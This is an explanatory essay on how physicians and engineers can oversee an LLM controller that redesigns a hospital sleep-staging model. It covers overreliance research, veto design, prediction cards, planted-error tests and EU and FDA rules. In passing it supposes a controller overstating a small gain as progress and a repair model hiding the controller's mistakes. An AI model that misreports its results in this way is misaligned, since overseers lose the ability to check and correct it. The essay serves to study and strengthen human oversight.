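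A written explanation can help people catch errors. In a task about flights, the AI had filtered the data in the wrong order, and one analyst noticed a problem from the prose alone. But some errors don't show in a description of the procedure. In another task, the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products but missed those sold as "Nivea Men". Selecting the brand and sorting by rating sounds right, so a reader would probably have to look through the brand names to find the mistake. A controller that never receives the recordings can't report this kind of error in its rationale, so somebody has to look at the data.

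### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Trials with clinicians come closer to the physician's profession, though they concern diagnoses and not model development. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Some cases came with a prediction from an ordinary AI model and others with one from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because the patient was old. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the areas of the X-rays that had influenced the model.

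Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations were supposed to let clinicians recognize the bias, but they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval includes zero, so the explanations did not clearly reduce the harm or worsen it.

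Those explanations were pictures, but Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested written advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Researchers call this overreliance. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes it as people failing to correct an AI's wrong recommendations. Because every physician read the LLM's text, the trial measures the harm of wrong advice but not the separate effect of the reasons given for it.

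Experts in other fields also have trouble spotting fluent false text. The survey of online investigations cites a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted fabricated reports about cyber threats as often as authentic ones.

### Summaries, long explanations and plans

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how different accounts of an agent's work affect the people who check it. The agent browsed the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In one of their studies, 12 employees of a technology company judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, and could always consult the full record of the agent's steps.

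| Summary | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 92% | 39% |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 83% | 52% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 100% | 65% |

With the flowchart, people recognized nearly all of the right answers but fewer than half of the wrong ones. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical, or that they might have done the same. Each kind of summary had its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a controller's rationale is more like the flowchart than the list, since it describes a chain of sensible steps without stating the assumptions behind them.

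Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list into a better display and compared it with the original one, with 12 new participants. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The time needed to recognize a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, versus 3.6).

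The green ticks next to the requirements may be one reason. They reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Longer explanations aren't necessarily more useful. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) used explanations to teach people a strategy. LLM judges rated long, well-structured, software-generated explanations highly, but people who read them did no better than people who worked the strategy out for themselves. Short explanations in which human experts stated the core rule did help learners who started out stronger. These results are exploratory, come from subgroups, and concern learning rather than trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues,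 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Readers are also poor at judging which parts of an LLM's reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which of several earlier steps had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the correct answer by changing the text and observing the effect. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Du and colleagues also found that importance is hard to judge from the text, though their judges were LLMs. Even if the reasons in a rationale are faithful, a physician may misjudge which of them the proposal depends on.

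Approving a plan in advance doesn't solve the problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an LLM agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan before carrying it out, and people could be involved at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in its execution where necessary. But people easily placed too much trust in plans that only seemed plausible. In the sleep system, a physician who approves the amplitude features is also approving a plan, and the repair model could still change the code afterwards.

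### Why a convincing explanation can hide an error

People often judge work they can't check by how well its author explains it. This works fairly well among human colleagues, because someone who can explain an experiment clearly and in detail has usually thought about it. LLMs write clearly about almost anything, so a clear explanation from one is much weaker evidence that the work is good. The comments about a "reasonable" process suggest that people still judge an LLM's work by its explanation.

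Readers also supply their own reasons for a model's behaviour. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues saw that the income model favoured widowed people and explained that they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who had received the rearranged charts, wrote that it made sense for education, full-time work and marriage to point to a high income. Domain knowledge can make this worse, because people who know more about a subject can think of more explanations for a strange result, and explanations they came up with themselves are hard to doubt.

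Checking also takes time, and skipping it is often reasonable. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) points out that people have much more to verify when they hand a whole data analysis to an LLM than when they use ordinary tools. How much they need to check depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

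A simple rule shows how these causes interact. If *p* is the probability that a rationale contains an error, *L* is the cost of missing it and *c* is the cost of a check that would find it, the check is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a missed error wastes an hour of a physician's time, and the physician believes one rationale in ten is wrong. Any check that takes less than six minutes is worthwhile. Now suppose the rationales are so well written that the physician's estimate falls to one in fifty. The limit drops to 72 seconds, and the physician stops making a five-minute check that would still save time on average, because the real error rate hasn't changed.

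### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation can also lower *c*, which is the main reply to the discouraging results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard, an explanation that was easy to check reduced overreliance. It made little difference for easier mazes, because people could solve those themselves with about as much effort. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many earlier explanations had failed because they didn't make checking easier.

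Explanations are unusually easy to check when the task is a maze. If the AI marks a path, anyone can quickly tell whether it is right by tracing it to see if it runs into a wall. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis can be checked this conclusively, since highlighting part of an X-ray doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia.

Machine learning offers some quick checks. One participant in the *XAutoML* study, an AutoML researcher, replayed a search with the visual tool and saw that in the second half it suddenly began to favour very short pipelines (a pipeline is the chain of steps from raw data to prediction). The researcher later looked into the program and found a bug. The tool revealed the shift in under two minutes, whereas finding the same information in the log file would have taken careful study. The researcher was helped by already knowing what the search was supposed to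 do.

The time saved in the web-browsing study also fits this account, because the new display led people to the evidence faster. But a display can make it easier to check the evidence the agent selected without making it easier to find what the agent left out. One participant said they could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the search had been complete.

If people doubted the AI in the maze task, they could solve the maze themselves, only more slowly, but a physician who can't program can't work out a network design alone. Realistically, the physician can accept the proposal, ask an engineer, or find some part of it that they can judge. An explanation is useful if it helps them find and judge that part quickly.

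### The part of the REM rationale that a physician recognizes

Nobody has tested how a physician would read the REM rationale, so what follows is inference. The rationale correctly states that low muscle tone is characteristic of REM sleep, which a physician would recognize at once and can confirm from memory. Confirming it could easily make further checks seem less urgent, as confirming the arithmetic did for the people checking the web agent.

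That sentence is the least informative about what is wrong with the model. Muscle tone is low in REM regardless of why the EMG model scored zero, so the sentence gives no reason to favor one cause over another. If the physician thought there was a 30% chance that missing features were to blame, they should still think so after reading it. The score of zero is just as quick to check and is about the model, but it doesn't help distinguish between the causes either.

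Expertise could still help here, as it helped the better programmers find silent defects, but nothing in the rationale prompts the physician to think about how the equipment stored the chin signal. If the controller had mentioned that, the physician could have checked something both familiar and relevant to the fault.

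## Setting up a review in which the expert can change the outcome

A physician who remembers how the home equipment stored the chin signal might still be unable to stop the next training run. Hardarson and colleagues describe no step at which a person approves a proposal, so the hospital computer may have trained the new model before the physician opens the manifest. A review is useful only if the reviewer can spot the error and the system waits for the reviewer's answer before training the model.

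### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can do this only with causal power (the ability to change the result), epistemic access (enough knowledge to choose well), self-control (being in a state to act on that choice) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

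Causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. A comment field in the manifest could easily be one, because the controller may read the comment and propose the same features again. An approval request that defaults to yes after an hour could be another. A real veto would have to be built into the program on the hospital computer that already checks each instruction file before training. It could prevent a candidate from being trained without the physician's approval, and block a rejected change until a person reopens it. The physician must also be able to keep the old model in clinical use, whatever the search produces.

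An unattractive option is still a real option. If rejecting a proposal on Friday evening leaves the hardware idle until Monday, the physician can still reject it but will be reluctant to. The hospital can reduce that reluctance by letting the controller work on another binary model in the meantime. Having a choice may also affect how well people feel they understand the situation. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

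Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision, though not everything. For the REM proposal, the physician needs to know what would change, how reliable the current scores are, how the recorder stored the chin signal, and what happens if the physician approves or rejects the proposal. The controller's log isn't a reliable source for the storage format, so someone at the hospital should write a one-page data sheet for each sensor and show it next to every proposal.

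The order in which the physician reads these things also matters. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a system's output first tend to notice information that agrees with it. As one remedy, they discuss showing the output only after the person has formed a view. The physician could look at the scores and the data sheet, write down a likely cause of the zero, and then read the rationale. The physician's note should stay hidden from the controller until the controller has written its own diagnosis.

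Self-control here depends mostly on time and attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which makes oversight ineffective even if the person means well. A physician who approves proposals on a phone between patients has a similar problem. A protected hour twice a week would be better, if the search can wait.

Reviewers can have bad intentions without being malicious. A physician who has promised the department a working tool by autumn has a reason to approve doubtful proposals. Some reviewers will also approve proposals they doubt if a rejection requires a written report and an approval takes one click, so the form should ask for one sentence of reasons for either decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that interface designers can't prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making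 the work satisfying.

Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as requirements for moral responsibility, so a hospital can't fairly blame a physician whom it named as overseer but gave no veto. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this kind of blame-shifting is common. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Requiring oversight can make things worse, because it creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the people who operate the system. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review that evidence, before using an algorithm.

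Green's main examples are single decisions about people, such as one made by a judge who receives a defendant's risk score. Reviewing a model under development is easier in some ways, because there is more time and most mistakes waste computation before they can affect a patient. But the demand for evidence still applies. The four conditions can't replace it, because they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, and the only way to find out is to measure whether physicians catch errors.

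### A record that commits the controller before the run

What the physician can find out depends heavily on what the controller has to write down before the run. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov et al., 2026) describes a strict record for research agents, governed by a short document called a code of conduct. The agent may try a change in a working copy at any time, but may save it to the project only if it formed a supporting hypothesis beforehand. Each hypothesis in the record must come with a prediction, and each outcome with a comparison between the prediction and what happened. Measurements must come from the program that ran, not from the agent's description of it.

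Meng and colleagues applied such rules to three projects. In one, an agent sped up a numerical simulation, but the mechanism it gave couldn't account for the measured speedup. An ordinary log would have shown only a success, while this one recorded the speedup and the failed explanation separately. In another, the record showed that an agent training a language model kept retrying the same settings without detecting the repetition. Meng and colleagues found no sign that the rules made the results worse, but they report no comparison with agents working without the rules, and they call the cases small.

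The controller should give a numerical prediction and state what result would refute its explanation. Requiring a prediction isn't enough, because almost any change could satisfy "performance will improve" with a bit of luck. The optimizer by Chen and colleagues requires the expected direction of an effect, which is easier to satisfy than a numerical prediction.

The record also has to keep the controller's original proposal separate from later repairs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a study that shows why. GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, and its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After an outside program returned the faulty plans for revision, 88 were valid. Anyone who kept only the final plans would have thought GPT-4 was a much better planner than it was. In the sleep system, the smaller LLM that repairs bugs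 could hide the controller's mistakes in the same way.

### A complete card for the REM proposal

The record could take the form of one card per cycle. In the example below, the claim about muscle tone and the proposed remedy come from the rationale that Hardarson and colleagues describe. **All the numbers, and everything else on the card, are invented.**

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| *Before the run* | |
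| Change | Give the EMG model for REM simple amplitude features, calculated before the rescaling step |
| Claim | The model misses REM because its network can't work out muscle tone from the chin signal |
| Evidence from the log | EMG model for REM: F1 0.00, AUC 0.52 (results of cycle 11, line 48). Combined model: F1 0.58 ± 0.08 for REM, 0.60 ± 0.06 for N1 (same file, line 7) |
| Evidence from elsewhere | Muscle tone is low in REM (textbook, not measured in this hospital's data) |
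| Prediction | EMG model: F1 for REM between 0.40 and 0.60. Combined model: F1 for REM up by at least 0.03 |
| What would refute the claim | An F1 below 0.20 with the new features |
| Engineer's addition | Also train the old network without the rescaling. An F1 above 0.20 would refute the claim too |
| Physician's decision | Approved with a correction: "The recorder stores amplitude once per second. Use those values directly." |
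| *After the run* | |
| Code that ran | As approved, except that the repair model corrected the length of one list |
| Result | New features: F1 0.50. Old network without rescaling: F1 0.46. Combined model: F1 for REM 0.59, up by 0.01 |
| Comparison | Prediction for the EMG model met. Prediction for the combined model missed. Claim refuted |
| Next step | Check the rescaling in the other four EMG models |

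Without the engineer's addition, this card would have recorded a correct prediction and a confirmed claim. The card also shows that REM may not be the weakest stage, since the REM and N1 scores differ by much less than their margins.

An ordinary program should fill in the result and the comparison, because the controller might describe a result of 0.01 as progress towards a predicted 0.03. Nobody should be able to edit the upper half of the card after training starts. To change its prediction, the controller can open a new card. Rejected proposals need cards too, so that the physician can see when the controller proposes one again in different words.

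Over time, the cards provide a track record. If the result fell within the predicted range on 7 of 20 cards, the controller's predictions hold about 35% of the time, with a margin of 21 percentage points, so a forecast of "strong precision gains" deserves little weight. Samani and Atkeson recommend adjusting reliance on an LLM in this way as evidence about it accumulates. The estimate applies only to similar proposals, because a controller that predicts the effects of wider layers well may still predict the effects of new features poorly.

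The physician and the engineer can test the hypothesis on a card whether or not it was the controller's real reason, and they can keep a refuted claim from shaping later cycles. The card doesn't make the rationale faithful, since the controller could write a good hypothesis to go with a recipe it remembered.

### How often the physician should look

Hardarson and colleagues ran 30 cycles on the sleep data. If each card takes ten minutes to review, the time the physician spends depends on which cards they read. The numbers of exceptions and changes of direction below are guesses for illustration.

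| Review point | Cards | Time | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cycle | 30 | 5 hours | Errors that a tired or hurried reader passes over |
| Exceptions only | 6 | 1 hour | Errors that produce a normal-looking result |
| Changes of direction only | 4 | 40 minutes | Errors within one line of work, and a search that should change direction but doesn't |

Reviewing every cycle gives the physician a long series of mostly acceptable proposals, and by the thirtieth card they may sign with very little thought. Sterz and colleagues note that people understandably turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that a long period without bad consequences can make them careless.

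Having the physician review only exceptions saves time, but whoever defines an exception decides what the physician never sees. A fixed program, rather than the controller, should apply the rules for flagging exceptions. Sensible triggers include a missed prediction, a refuted claim, a crash, a repair that changed the method, and a gain larger than the arithmetic allows. These rules would have flagged the REM card because of the extra run with the old network. Without that run and the prediction for the combined model, the card would have passed as a routine success.

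A change of direction is a good time for a physician to review the work, because a move from the chin sensor to the eye sensor, for example, raises questions about physiology. But reviewing only at these points would have failed with Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which kept varying a design it had already called exhausted, so there was no change of direction to trigger a review. A simple addition is to call the physician after five cycles without an improvement.

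A mixed schedule makes more sense than any of the three alone. The physician could read the six exceptions, the four changes of direction and four random cards from the other 20, which would take 2 hours and 20 minutes. The random cards test the triggers. If two of the four are wrong, the triggers miss too much. Finding none wrong is only weak evidence that the triggers work, because about half of the unread cards could still be wrong. If all 20 random cards from five searches are clean, that upper limit falls to about 14%.

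### Which decisions suit whom

A physician's approval of the REM card shouldn't count as approval of the code. If the form has a single "approved" box, the engineer may assume the physician has judged the whole proposal, and the physician may assume the same of the engineer. It is better to ask each person specific questions they can answer.

| Question | Who decides | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
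| Are the labels right? | Physician | Intervals on which the model and the technician disagree |
| Is a sensor faulty? | Physician or sleep technician | The raw signal and the data sheet |
| Which errors matter most? | Physician | What each error would change for a patient |
| Is the remaining gain worth pursuing? | Physician | The largest possible gain, and what it would mean in the clinic |
| Does the code match the description? | Machine-learning reviewer | Every changed line, including repairs |
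| Are training, validation and test data separate? | Machine-learning reviewer | Patient lists and earlier uses of the test data |
| Is the gain more than luck? | Machine-learning reviewer | Repeated runs, ablations and margins |
| Has the search overfitted the validation set? | Machine-learning reviewer | The gap between validation scores and scores on new patients |

A physician needs to check the technician's labels because every score in the log treats them as correct, so no rationale based on the scores would reveal doubtful ones. The physician can review 50 intervals where the model and the technician chose different stages, without knowing which choice was whose. If the physician sides with the model half the time, part of the controller's work is going into reproducing doubtful labels.

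The physician should also decide which errors matter, because macro-F1 weights every sleep stage equally, which may not suit the clinic. Labeling 40 wake intervals as N1 adds 20 minutes to the patient's measured sleep, which could matter to someone with insomnia, while labeling 40 N3 intervals as N2 leaves total sleep time unchanged. The physician can state before the search that the first mistake is worse, and the engineer can turn that into a measure for the controller to improve.

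The search should continue only if both the physician and the machine-learning reviewer agree. The physician can stop it when further gains would make no difference to patients, and the machine-learning reviewer can stop it when the validation scores no longer predict how the model does on new patients.

This arrangement only partly fulfills the original hope, since the hospital still needs someone who understands machine learning, though not at every step. One engineer could serve several clinics by reviewing exceptions, changes of method and the final model, while the physicians answer their own questions in between.

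### Testing the review with planted errors

A hospital can test how well its review works by planting errors in the proposals. An engineer takes 60 sound proposals from earlier searches and gives 20 of them a false premise. One might redesign the EMG model for REM because of a zero that belongs to N1. Another might extract an amplitude from a signal that the recorder has already reduced to an amplitude. The physician knows that some proposals contain planted errors, but not how many or which. None of the 60 goes to training.

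Suppose the physician flags 12 of the 20 false rationales and 8 of the 40 sound ones, for a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 25 points. This physician therefore does better than someone who flags at random, but the test can't measure precisely how much better.

To find out whether the rationales contributed anything, the hospital should also have physicians judge proposals without them. For each proposal they review, physicians should receive the proposed change, the scores and the data sheet, and decide whether the proposal has a sound basis. They should receive the controller's rationale for only some of the proposals. A physician who has seen a proposal's rationale can't judge that proposal afresh, so each proposal should go to some physicians with the rationale and to others without it.

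Suppose physicians without rationales flag 11 of 20 false proposals (55%) and 4 of 40 sound ones (10%). The rationales would then have helped physicians catch few or no additional errors and perhaps doubled the false alarms. If physicians without rationales instead flagged 7 of the 20 false proposals and 8 of the 40 sound ones, the rationales would seem to have raised the share of errors caught from 35% to 60%. But the margin of error on that gain is about 30 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With five physicians in each group, all judging 20 false proposals, the margin would shrink to about 13 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are correlated.

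The two rates also allow the hospital to estimate whether the review is worth the time. Let *p* be the share of real proposals that are false, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If a missed error costs *L*, a wrongly flagged proposal costs *R*, and each review costs *c*, the review pays off when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

Suppose one proposal in ten is false, a missed error wastes three hours, a false alarm takes up half an hour of an engineer's time and a review takes five minutes. If reviewers catch 60% of false proposals and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones, review saves an average of 10.8 minutes per proposal but takes 10.4, including time spent on false alarms, so it barely saves time overall. Three quarters of all flags would be false alarms, and an engineer who receives mostly false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. Cutting the false-alarm rate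 to 10% would reduce the time spent per proposal to 7.7 minutes.

Samani and Atkeson make the same kind of calculation for an LLM checker. GPT-4, judging the block plans, accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones, so 100 checks stopped only seven bad plans. Current models may do much better, so a hospital that wants an LLM to screen cards for the physician can give it the same planted-error test.

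Crude planted errors will make the review look better than it is, so the engineer should plant errors that resemble mistakes found in earlier searches. The hospital should report detection rates separately for sensor facts, misread scores and code, because a physician may catch most errors about sensors and almost none in code. Errors are also more frequent in the test than in normal work, which may make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Occasionally planting a faulty card in the regular review gives a more realistic figure, but an engineer must intercept the card before training. This might also help keep reviewers alert, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent defects right after a visible failure.

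The hospital should decide beforehand what it will do if the physicians miss most of the errors. Green's argument suggests that it should then stop counting their review as a safeguard. For errors that matter even when rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that stops them from taking effect. A small example is a program that blocks training when the same patient appears on both sides of the split, which doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert.

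### What European and American law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for overreliance.

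This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but being aware of a bias doesn't give a reviewer time to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on providers, the companies that develop the systems, and for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is "in use", so it covers the finished sleep-staging model and the clinician who reads its output, but not a physician who reviews the controller's proposals during development. Other parts of the Act do apply during development, including requirements for technical documentation and for the quality of training, validation and test data. A set of record cards could be useful for that documentation, though the Act doesn't require them.

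Article 14 isn't yet binding in December 2026, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that simple devices certified by their own makers don't count as high-risk. Software that helps to diagnose patients usually needs an outside assessment, so a commercial sleep-staging model would probably count as high-risk. A model that a hospital builds only for its own patients may fall under different device rules, so the hospital should get legal advice.

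Redesigning an existing model could bring it under the new rules. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the law that made the July changes (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A controller that keeps proposing new network designs could easily produce such a change.

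The requirements for medical devices may also become weaker before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already offers equal or better protection, and it may limit Article 14 and neighbouring articles in those cases. A separate reform, proposed in December 2025, would go further by giving device law precedence over the AI Act for medical AI, according to a specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD cited by RAPS. The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. This concern doesn't depend on its members' commercial interest in such tests.

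In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes a plan that describes future changes, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

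Under the guidance, a plan should describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It could include retraining the EMG model on new patients, with the design fixed and a minimum score agreed beforehand. A plan that let a controller freely redesign any of the fifteen binary models would probably be too open. Like a plan, a record card fixes the change and the test in advance, but a physician's signature on the card can't replace the FDA's authorization. Neither set of rules gives the physician a veto over a training run during development, so the hospital has to build one into its own software.
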